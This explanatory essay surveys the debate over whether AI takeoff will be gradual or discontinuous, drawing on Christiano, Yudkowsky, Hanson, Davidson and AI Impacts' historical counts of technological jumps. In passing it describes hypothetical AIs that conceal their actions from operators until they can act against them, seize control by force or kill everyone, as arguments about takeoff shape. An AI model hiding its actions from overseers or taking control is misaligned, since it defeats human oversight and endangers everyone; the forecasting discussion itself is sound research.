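# Is Gradual Progress the Default in Forecasts of AI Takeoff, and Who Must Prove Otherwise?

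## What do "gradual" and "discontinuous" mean in forecasts of AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the passage of artificial intelligence from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Some forecasters expect many small steps, each close to what an observer would have predicted from earlier progress, while others expect one or a few advances that go far beyond it. The debate took its modern form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could surpass humanity in a very short time, while Hanson expected smoother progress made of many specialised parts. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, restated the case for smooth progress in an essay called *Takeoff speeds*. The same year AI Impacts, a research group that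 collects evidence on the future of AI, reviewed the arguments for a jump in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It found none of them convincing, though it left the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay section by section in September 2021, and the two then argued in a chat, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

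Much of the argument is about which view should be the default, meaning the view to hold before looking at evidence particular to the case. Whoever departs from the default has the burden of proof, which is the obligation to supply evidence. AI Impacts and Christiano start from gradual progress and ask what evidence there is for a jump. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano assumes this starting point in his essay without arguing for it. Settling the dispute requires a definition of "gradual", and the participants have used several.

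Like Yudkowsky, Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In the chat, he describes AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps doubles it again within six months, then within three. They disagree about the period before that. Christiano thinks AI well short of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) will already have transformed the economy, so the most powerful systems will arrive in a world in upheaval. Yudkowsky thinks the weaker systems may change rather little, and the world may look fairly normal until shortly before the end.

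### Speed and continuity

The oldest definitions in common use classify takeoffs by duration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), according to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary in a historical study for AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. Bostrom measures from the point when AI reaches roughly human level. Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about what happens before that point, so a forecaster could side with Christiano and still expect a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

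Gradual, or continuous, progress stays close to what one would expect from past trends, which may be steep. A quantity that has tripled every month for ten years, and triples again this month, is growing continuously and extremely fast. If a quantity that grows by 1 per cent a year suddenly gains thirty years' growth, its progress is discontinuous, although it is only about 35 per cent larger.

Christiano's accelerating research field is a case of the first kind of motion. If the time needed for each doubling kept halving, from six months to three to six weeks, infinitely many doublings would fit into one year. No real process could continue that way, but the arithmetic shows how steep a curve can become without a break. AI Impacts concedes a similar point about feedback loops in general. If each step in AI makes the next only slightly faster, the result is not strictly a discontinuity, but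 growth that became fast enough soon enough would look much like one from where we stand now.

Christiano nevertheless called his view "slow takeoff", and the name has caused confusion ever since. One of his section headings reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), explains the paradox by laying the "slow" curve over the "fast" one. The slow curve is higher at every point, because AI has been doing useful work all along. Yudkowsky objects that this picture holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, while people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later. On a graph that allowed for this, the slow curve would start to climb a little before the fast one peaked and reach its own height afterwards. He is right that the comparison depends on what one holds fixed, but the date of arrival is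 a separate question from the shape of the curve, and Christiano's definition does not link them.

Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner in calendar time than a sharp one, because in a smooth takeoff AI is already helping to build more AI, whereas in a sharp one it contributes little until late. Raemon, who writes on the forum LessWrong, would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp" because policymakers might hear "slow" and conclude that they have decades.

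### How large is a jump?

AI Impacts, which gives the most exact definition, says a discontinuity occurs when a single advance pushes some measure of progress ["substantially above what would be expected"](#) from extrapolating past progress.

The size of the jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The group's example is a 2007 discontinuity in computer chess ratings, equal to a little over five years of progress at that rate.

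AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a discontinuity in years. The gain since the last reading is divided by the average rate of progress up to that reading, and the years between the two readings are then subtracted. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device brings it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

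The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the researcher's choices, as an invented example shows. On some test, the best AI system scored 20 points eight years ago and scores 100 today. That is an average gain of 10 points a year, so the trend for next year is 110. If a new system scores 170 next year, it is 60 points above the trend, which is a six-year discontinuity at 10 points a year.

If the same readings are plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage gains, a straight line means exponential growth. The line from 20 to 100 rises by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, the step from 100 to 170 would take about 2.6 years, but it took one, so the discontinuity shrinks to 1.6 years. Two earlier readings are too few to show whether the earlier growth was linear or exponential. AI Impacts uses judgement in such cases, leaning towards exponential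 curves when the shape is ambiguous and towards straight lines when the data do not bend upwards.

Jumps can disappear when progress is measured against a third kind of curve, a hyperbolic one, whose doubling times keep getting shorter. Assuming linear or exponential progress, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the largest Royal Navy warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. Neither measure shows any discontinuities against a suitable hyperbolic curve.

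Whether progress looks discontinuous can depend as much on the measure as on the curve. Suppose the system that scored 170 costs two dollars per question to run and its predecessor cost one. Points per dollar have fallen from 100 to 85, so there is no jump on that measure. Real technologies can also be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists measures including the cotton cleaned per minute in a laboratory, the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of the result and the number of injured workers. It excludes measures that could be constructed just to contain a jump. It also treats the first appearance of anything separately, because the number of scooters of a new brand, for example, goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress.

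Yudkowsky makes a related point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. He says AlphaGo added only a little to the technology AI researchers already had, but its playing strength broke the trend in Go. Progress can therefore be gradual in the underlying technology but not in the resulting performance, and a forecaster has to say which they mean.

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress also means that the faster a trend is, the larger a jump must be to count as discontinuous. This matters for AI, where many trends are steep. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of more than ten years (it found 88, in cases chosen largely because they looked likely to contain some). If a measure normally doubles every year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a result about a thousand times above trend. A result eight times above trend would astonish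 people in the field but would count as only three years, too few to be reported.

### Trends that appear only in hindsight

A curve can fit the whole record even if nobody could have extrapolated it at the time. A historian can choose the hyperbola for the warships after seeing all the data, but a shipbuilder in 1700 had only the early data.

AI Impacts tries to judge progress from the shipbuilder's position, reassessing the trend at each new reading using only earlier data. It doesn't expect further leaps after a single one, but after two in a row it recognises a new, faster trend and measures the next reading against that. This method can still miss a sudden jump. If a measure stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, the calculation shows no discontinuity, because the new reading is back on the old trend line. Someone watching during the standstill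 might have revised that line long before the jump.

AI Impacts also distinguishes "robust" discontinuities, where a researcher judges that the new reading clearly departs from an established trend. When the data are sparse or erratic, even a reading calculated to be many years ahead of the best-guess trend line may not be very surprising.

Yudkowsky also argues that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that pointed to the final one. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Some part of the process is always continuous, but that continuity doesn't provide a useful warning.

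That is a problem for one of Christiano's central claims, that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, which is nearly impossible to refute on its own. But Christiano also estimates that the gap will likely be years, and that the earlier systems would bring economic growth of something like 50 per cent a year.

An exchange in the chat shows how much work it takes to make such a claim precise. Christiano predicts that at some point AI will make humans and AI together twice as good at further AI research. Yudkowsky asks whether an old-fashioned program that helps lay out computer chips would satisfy this prediction, if the chips let researchers write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano answers that the entire field must achieve twice as much, with all the bottlenecks that occur in practice, and that he will have been wrong if human gatekeepers keep that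 from ever happening. This prediction is much better than the one about "very powerful" AI because we can say in advance what would count against it, even if the speed of a whole research field is hard to measure.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano's formal definition uses world economic output, which avoids having to choose among technical measures. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the test would be trivial, since an economy that doubles within a year has usually doubled within the four years that include it.

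Kokotajlo checked whether a faster takeoff would be unprecedented. He searched estimates of world output for times when it doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, apparently without having earlier doubled within 24,000 years. He calls this case less clear because the records are so thin. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so by this test it was a slow takeoff.

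Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) turns the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his figures, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and those since 1913 had ratios below 2. For AI, his best guess is that a couple of ratios will be 3 or 4, and he puts the chance that some ratio exceeds 8 at more than one in five.

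An economy could pass the test for slow takeoff even if AI output grew very quickly. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is held at 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, and takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

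If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5, and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. Over the preceding four years, the total rises only from about 1.00 to 1.5. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though AI output follows the same exponential curve throughout and AI Impacts would find no discontinuity in it. So "slow takeoff" and "gradual progress" are different claims, and evidence that AI improves smoothly is not in itself evidence that Christiano's four-year doubling will come first.

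### Is world output the right thing to watch?

Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact, and either could be faster than the other. Capabilities might rise very quickly while regulation and safety concerns hold back their use, and if those obstacles eased over decades, the economic effect would be slow. Or regulation might keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with its own goals took control by force, and the impact would then be far more sudden than the improvement in capabilities.

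World output is still a reasonable measure because, as Davidson points out, it correlates with military power, technological progress and the total productive capacity of civilisation. But it can lag behind AI capabilities, because production takes more than thinking. Houses, for example, need materials and machines as well as plans. In Davidson's model, even unlimited thinking by AI systems raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Economic signs may therefore appear long after AI systems have acquired dangerous abilities.

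Kokotajlo has pressed this criticism furthest. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before output accelerates. Winning over a government might take one very capable and very expensive system, whereas speeding up the world economy takes cheap systems, new factories and years of adoption. He compares this to European empire. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output looked much as it had for centuries. Christiano disputed the parallel, arguing that growth was already unusual in the country that mattered, since Britain's population grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Both may be right, because a change can be plain in one country and invisible in the world total,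 which is a reason to be wary of the world total.

Yudkowsky goes further still. In his main scenario, world output stays on trend, growing at around 5 per cent a year, until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks output tends to return to trend because so much of the economy depends on permission and adoption. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. On this view there is never a four-year doubling, and smooth output growth is no reason to expect a safe outcome.

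Steady economic growth so far is consistent with both forecasts. Christiano's allows for a period before the acceleration starts, and Yudkowsky's predicts no acceleration until almost the last moment. Only a four-year doubling of world output would distinguish them, and by then most of the decisions that depend on the answer would already have been made. Christiano grants that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. His forecast of gradual impact therefore depends partly on an assumption about institutions.

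Davidson prefers to track capabilities directly. He asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, so the measure leaves out most of the delay that worries Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky. Davidson admits that nobody can easily observe this percentage today.

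## Why would small design changes be expected to give smooth progress?

Christiano argues that progress will be gradual because, before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse and has a slightly smaller effect on the world. People who want that effect will pay for the slightly worse AI as soon as it is worth the money, rather than wait for the better one. The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI and its predecessor, and so on back to the present. If every step holds, AI cannot go from little influence to overwhelming influence in one move.

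Scott Alexander gives the common-sense version of the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a less impressive version a little earlier, and it would still have been pretty good. Christiano's own version, in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, has more conditions. He says that for most goals, it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse job. If many people pursue the goal, and the worse version is both easier and almost as good, someone will find it first. Any of these conditions can fail, and Christiano doesn't present the argument as a proof. According to Alexander's summary, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

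The safest part of the argument is that precursors (earlier, slightly worse versions) will exist. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a computer model by Arthur and Polak in which logic gates evolve towards several design goals. The more complex designs could appear only after designs of intermediate complexity, and designs that did more replaced those that did less. This result supports the idea that complicated designs have simpler ancestors, but it does not show whether the ancestors were nearly as good, because Arthur and Polak did not model improvements in performance.

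That gap matters because a small change in design can make a large difference to performance, as with AlphaGo. If Christiano means that a precursor is "slightly worse" in design, precursors are almost certain to exist, but they might achieve very little. If he means that it achieves slightly less, its effect is close to the later system's by definition, but nothing guarantees that anyone will build it. He needs a precursor that is close in both respects, so he needs a reason to think that small changes in design usually bring small changes in performance.

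### A model of many small improvements

One reason is averaging. Suppose a product has a hundred parts that cost a pound each. An engineer who halves the cost of one part cuts the total cost by only half a per cent. If many engineers work on many parts, large savings on some parts in a given year are averaged with small savings on others, so the total falls fairly steadily.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this idea into a mathematical model to explain why the cost per unit of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units made doubles. Researchers have reported this pattern since a 1936 study of aircraft production. The fall is typically 20 per cent, so the 200th unit costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th.

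In the model, a technology consists of components, each with its own cost, and the cost of the technology is the sum. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the costs of others that depend on it. Innovation then proceeds by trial and error:

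1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component whose cost depends on it, including itself. These form its cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for each component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

In the simplest case, a technology has a single component, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1. When the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten finds something cheaper, and when it is 0.01, one in a hundred does. A success halves the cost on average, because random numbers below 0.1, for example, average 0.05. The average percentage saving from each success therefore stays the same, but the expected wait for the next success doubles whenever the cost halves. If the cost is *c*, the average saving per attempt is the chance of success, *c*, times the average saving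 from a success, *c*/2, or *c*²/2. A cost that falls at this rate ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts. The exact average after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*), which is 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after ninety-nine.

Success is rarer when components depend on each other. If two components have to change together, both new costs must be small for their sum to be small. The chance that *d* random costs between 0 and 1 add up to less than *C* (where *C* is at most 1) is *C* to the power *d*, divided by 1 × 2 × … × *d*. For a total of 0.2, the chance is one in 5 with one component, one in 50 with two and one in 750 with three.

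Improvements become less likely as the cluster's cost falls. Halving the cost divides an attempt's chance of success by 2 if the cluster has one component, by 4 if it has two and by 8 if it has three. A success still saves the same fraction of the cost on average. The average saving per attempt is therefore proportional to *c* to the power *d* + 1, where *c* is the cluster's cost and *d* is its number of components. As a result, the cost after *t* attempts is eventually proportional to *t* to the power −1/*d*.

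| Components that change together | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 84% | 16 times as many |

With three components per cluster, the model reproduces the familiar 20 per cent saving. The general formula also covers cases where cheap options are scarcer than expensive ones, which slows improvement further. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, although a technology with more components takes longer to reach it.

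Each accepted change in this model suddenly lowers the cost of the components it affects. The overall curves are smooth because there are many components of similar weight, so smoothness doesn't require inventions to be small. The curves are also smooth relative to the number of attempts, not necessarily over time. If researchers made ten times as many attempts in one year as in all previous years together, the cost in the three-component case would fall by a little over half that year, a sharp break but a small one for so much effort.

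### Where the model gives stalls and sudden drops

So far every component has had a cluster of the same size. In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers can improve a component by working on it directly or on another component whose cluster includes it. How fast it improves depends mainly on the smallest cluster that contains it, because small clusters are the easiest to improve. Components that belong only to large clusters improve slowly, so they make up a growing share of the total cost as everything else gets cheaper.

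McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components, running each 50,000 times. In one, four components were tied as the slowest to improve, each with a smallest cluster of two. Their costs stayed comparable, and the total cost fell steadily. In another, one component was the slowest, with a smallest cluster of four, while the next slowest had a smallest cluster of two. The slowest component came to dominate the total cost, which then hardly moved for long periods and fell steeply on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve that component succeeded.

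If a design has ten parts that cost £10 each, halving the cost of one part cuts the total by 5 per cent. If instead one part costs £91 and the other nine cost £1 each, halving the cost of the expensive part cuts the total by more than 45 per cent. The same kind of trial and error therefore produces steady progress in the first design and occasional large jumps in the second. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement is close to the question of whether intelligence has a single dominant bottleneck, which the model can't settle.

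McNerney and colleagues point out that the inventors in their model guess at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, whereas real designers do learn, and that the dependencies between components never change. They propose testing the model by comparing the interdependence of real designs with their historical rates of improvement, but they had not done so, and they note that the difficulty of improving a single component is hard to measure separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticizes this whole family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. A discovery in physics can open up options that rearranging existing components would not have found.

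The model's most serious limit for Christiano's purposes is its assumption that a technology's total cost is the sum of its components' costs. It starts with a technology that already works and makes it cheaper. Where several parts are all necessary, as in an aeroplane, performance can stay at zero until the last one is in place, and the model doesn't represent this. It therefore gives good reason to expect smooth improvement in a working technology with many comparable parts, but much less reason to expect a new technology to arrive smoothly.

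### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Robin Hanson has long argued that real innovation resembles the even design more than the one with a single bottleneck. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), he calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large packages, and says a vast research literature finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. He names nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records the same view, again allowing for a few bigger innovations once in a while.

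Hanson's main interest is slightly different from Christiano's. He expects change to be rapid once AI can replace most human workers, but spread across the world. A team could get far ahead of the others only by making a single large advance, and he thinks such advances are rare. For the same reason, his view did not change much after AlphaGo Zero, the later DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. He says one large earthquake should not much change your estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, although two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

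Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If you divide the number of citations each paper receives by the average for its discipline and year, the results are distributed in nearly the same way in most disciplines. He reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, its citations should be unusually unequal, and he expected to find that they were not. The test is weak, as he partly recognised. Citations might follow a paper's rank rather than the size of its advance, in which case the best paper of the year would get the same share whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next. Companies and armies also have reasons to keep their most valuable results out of journals.

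In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson lists several things that must all happen for one project to race ahead, including a very lumpy advance and a technology that broadly improves abilities, and calls each quite rare. One reader objected that these two are correlated, because an AI able to improve itself might well bring fast, lumpy progress. If so, multiplying their separate probabilities can't show that the combination is extremely unlikely.

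In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discusses a report by Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation and image recognition, often supplied by separate firms. Each service would be too narrow to pose much risk of taking over the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had done better than systems assembled from parts, so he expected a single general agent to beat the services at most tasks once someone could build one. Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of structure and that systems of wider scope will need more. The component model fits Drexler's picture much better than Shah's, because a firm can list its services and their costs, while a network trained as a whole has no obvious list of parts whose contributions add up.

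### Does smoothness depend on money and competition?

Christiano's argument is more about crowded fields than about innovation in general. If something is obviously valuable, he argues, many people will work on it, and where spending is heavy, most progress is gradual by most measures. People find the large, easy gains early, and after that a big improvement takes a lot of work. Progress can still jump in neglected fields. He says this happened with AlphaGo because individual programmers had written the best Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Even so, he thinks the jump equaled only a few years of earlier progress.

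Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that does not work at all until someone tells its builders about such a trick. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but argued that it does not happen to the best systems in the world, because their builders already know the tricks that give giant gains.

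This condition makes his forecast easier to check. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions to have been spent before the decisive period. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. The component model supports this, if attempts are proportional to spending. Such a year would multiply the total number of attempts by eleven and, with three components to a cluster, cut costs by 55 per cent.

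The rule that crowded fields progress gradually is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on powered aircraft, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Almost any sudden success looks like the work of a small group in an empty field if the field is defined narrowly enough. If a little-known method produced AGI tomorrow, a gradualist could defend the rule afterwards by saying that AI had been crowded but this method had not, even though the rule had not helped anyone predict the success.

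Christiano answers by drawing the boundary around the task. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He says new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones and, in important areas, attract serious investment well before they catch up, as with solar power, digital computers and early automobiles. An observer can then follow two continuous curves and estimate when they will cross. This is a real answer because one can name the task in advance. But it requires the new technology to be publicly visible for some time while it is still worse, and a secretive laboratory or a method that improves very quickly could shorten that time.

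Competition also supports the claim that people will build the slightly worse AI as soon as it is profitable. Christiano argues that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would merely transform the world, because it would earn six months of absurd profits. If so, the AI that could take over the world would arrive after another AI had already transformed it.

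Yudkowsky doubts that people find and take such opportunities so reliably. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* connects his view with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", an important truth that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky reads Christiano as assuming that no secrets remain on the way to AGI, since everyone will know the path and that it is profitable. He thinks the world overlooks a great deal, and cites its failure to prepare for Covid-19. He also thinks the law would forbid many of the profitable uses. Christiano replies that big ideas rarely have a big effect without much further work, and that the more people have searched an area, the less likely it is that an easy, decisive idea remains there.

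Christiano himself says that whether progress jumps depends mainly on whether someone builds the first version of a technology before or after it would be a very big deal. Competition leads people to build it earlier, provided investors can see the opportunity and are allowed to profit from it. Both conditions are likely to hold for a better coding assistant, but they are much less certain for an ability whose main use is illegal or a design that nobody outside one laboratory believes will work.

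### From parts to effects

A reader of Hanson's 2018 post offered the first atomic bomb as a counterexample. Many small improvements went into it. Each alone left the maximum yield of a nuclear device at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Hanson could therefore be right about the size of the innovations even though the yield rose in one very large jump.

Yudkowsky generalises this in his objection to Christiano. He argues that technology produces intelligence and intelligence then produces effects, and that a small difference can become a large one at either stage. An AI built on nineteen of the twenty key ideas need not have 95 per cent of the final system's intelligence, and even if it did, its effect might be tiny. For example, an AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because they would catch it if it acted against them,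 while one that could hide everything would act.

Alexander shows how a constant rate of improvement could look sudden from outside. He describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about progress on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes.

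Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussions covered by *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, concludes that we should estimate the effect of the first AGI from how intelligence works, much as we would estimate the effect of the first city-destroying bomb from physics. He thinks the modest effects of the first steam engine or telescope are a poor guide to either. Shah answered that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect something unusual, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. Their underlying disagreement is about whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

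Yudkowsky challenges gradualists to explain several cases in which, he says, a precursor had nearly all the ideas of its successor but almost none of the effect. One case is the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903, whose success he credits to their work on stability and their use of a wind tunnel. Christiano replies that this aeroplane had very little effect on the world. He says aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered economically, and an industry grew around them as they improved. He adds that the small reward for building one explains why so few people had been trying.

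That is a convincing account of economic impact, but aviation also had a later jump, when an aircraft industry already existed. The range of aeroplanes grew gradually, and for a long time none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first one that could was already far faster than the fastest ships, so the gradual growth in range led to a sudden drop in the record crossing time. According to the same summary, there would probably have been no such jump if the aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, because it was not much faster than a ship.

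Yudkowsky's next case is Bitcoin. He says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transaction volume. In his view, this was partly because an earlier digital currency, e-gold, had run into legal trouble. A version that was 10 per cent better would have been useless, and only a design that could escape the regulators was worth having. Christiano replied that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. A gradualist can add that Bitcoin began in 2009 with hardly any users and took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. Hardly anyone would have noticed a precursor with a tenth of its early traffic. Bitcoin is good evidence that a combination of ideas can arrive all at once, but its effect on the world grew over many years.

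Amazon is the weakest of the three examples. Yudkowsky asks where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 per cent of Amazon's market value. But market value measures what a company captures from its rivals as well as what it adds to the world. If two online shops are almost equally good, the better one may take nearly all the customers, even though they would have been nearly as well off with the other. Successful start-ups are also a selected group, so a fair test would average them with the many that failed. Even the most successful companies have taken years to grow large relative to the world economy.

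The Amazon case raises a harder problem for Christiano, because some uses of AI would be contests. A slightly worse medical AI would still cure most of the same patients, but a slightly weaker army can lose the whole war. Christiano replies that the weaker system would have come earlier, when it had no stronger rival. If the final AI could improve itself beyond all control in a day, he says, a system built years before could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. This again assumes that the earlier system could do the decisive task, only somewhat more slowly.

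## How often has technology jumped in the past?

Christiano's argument gives reasons to expect smooth progress but allows for exceptions. The historical record should show how common those exceptions are. Forecasters call the frequency of an event in comparable past cases its base rate. In its 2018 review, AI Impacts first asked how likely a jump would be if we knew nothing particular about AGI, then whether AGI was special. It judged the base rate extremely low. By then it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and a somewhat faster aeroplane.

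AI Impacts also used the low base rate of jumps to answer arguments that AGI will bring one. Some people expect a jump because intelligence may rest on one simple idea. AI Impacts replied that society has found many simple ideas before, so if jumps are rare, simple ideas can't often cause them. Others argue that by the time a machine can replace a human driver, it will be far better than people at some parts of driving, such as noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that one process replaces another all the time, with few jumps. If jumps turned out to be more common than AI Impacts believed in 2018, both replies would weaken, and so would the default of gradual progress.

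### The count of 2020

Two years later, AI Impacts published a much larger survey. The group had gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It pursued the cases for which it could find data, but about fifty were still uninvestigated or unfinished. The completed part covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to particle accelerator energies.

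Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained at least one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps appeared in sparse or erratic data. AI Impacts called a jump robust if it clearly departed from an established trend, and found robust jumps of more than a hundred years in 12 trends, or 32 per cent. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps in the survey came from 63 events. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

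| Date | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
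| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

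Several of these events changed very little. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. It never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss until its owners sold it. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells about 25 miles up, far above any earlier record, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

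Some celebrated inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of trend, partly because doctors already had an effective but harsh drug. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the earlier data are too poor to be sure. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before the gin. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years either.

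Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in product features, such as the size of a ship. Far fewer were in product performance, meaning measures closer to what the product is for, such as how much cotton a person can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features contained 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends in performance contained two, neither equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people try harder, since shipowners wanted profitable ships more than enormous ones. However, six trends are too few to prove it, and the researchers assigned the categories themselves.

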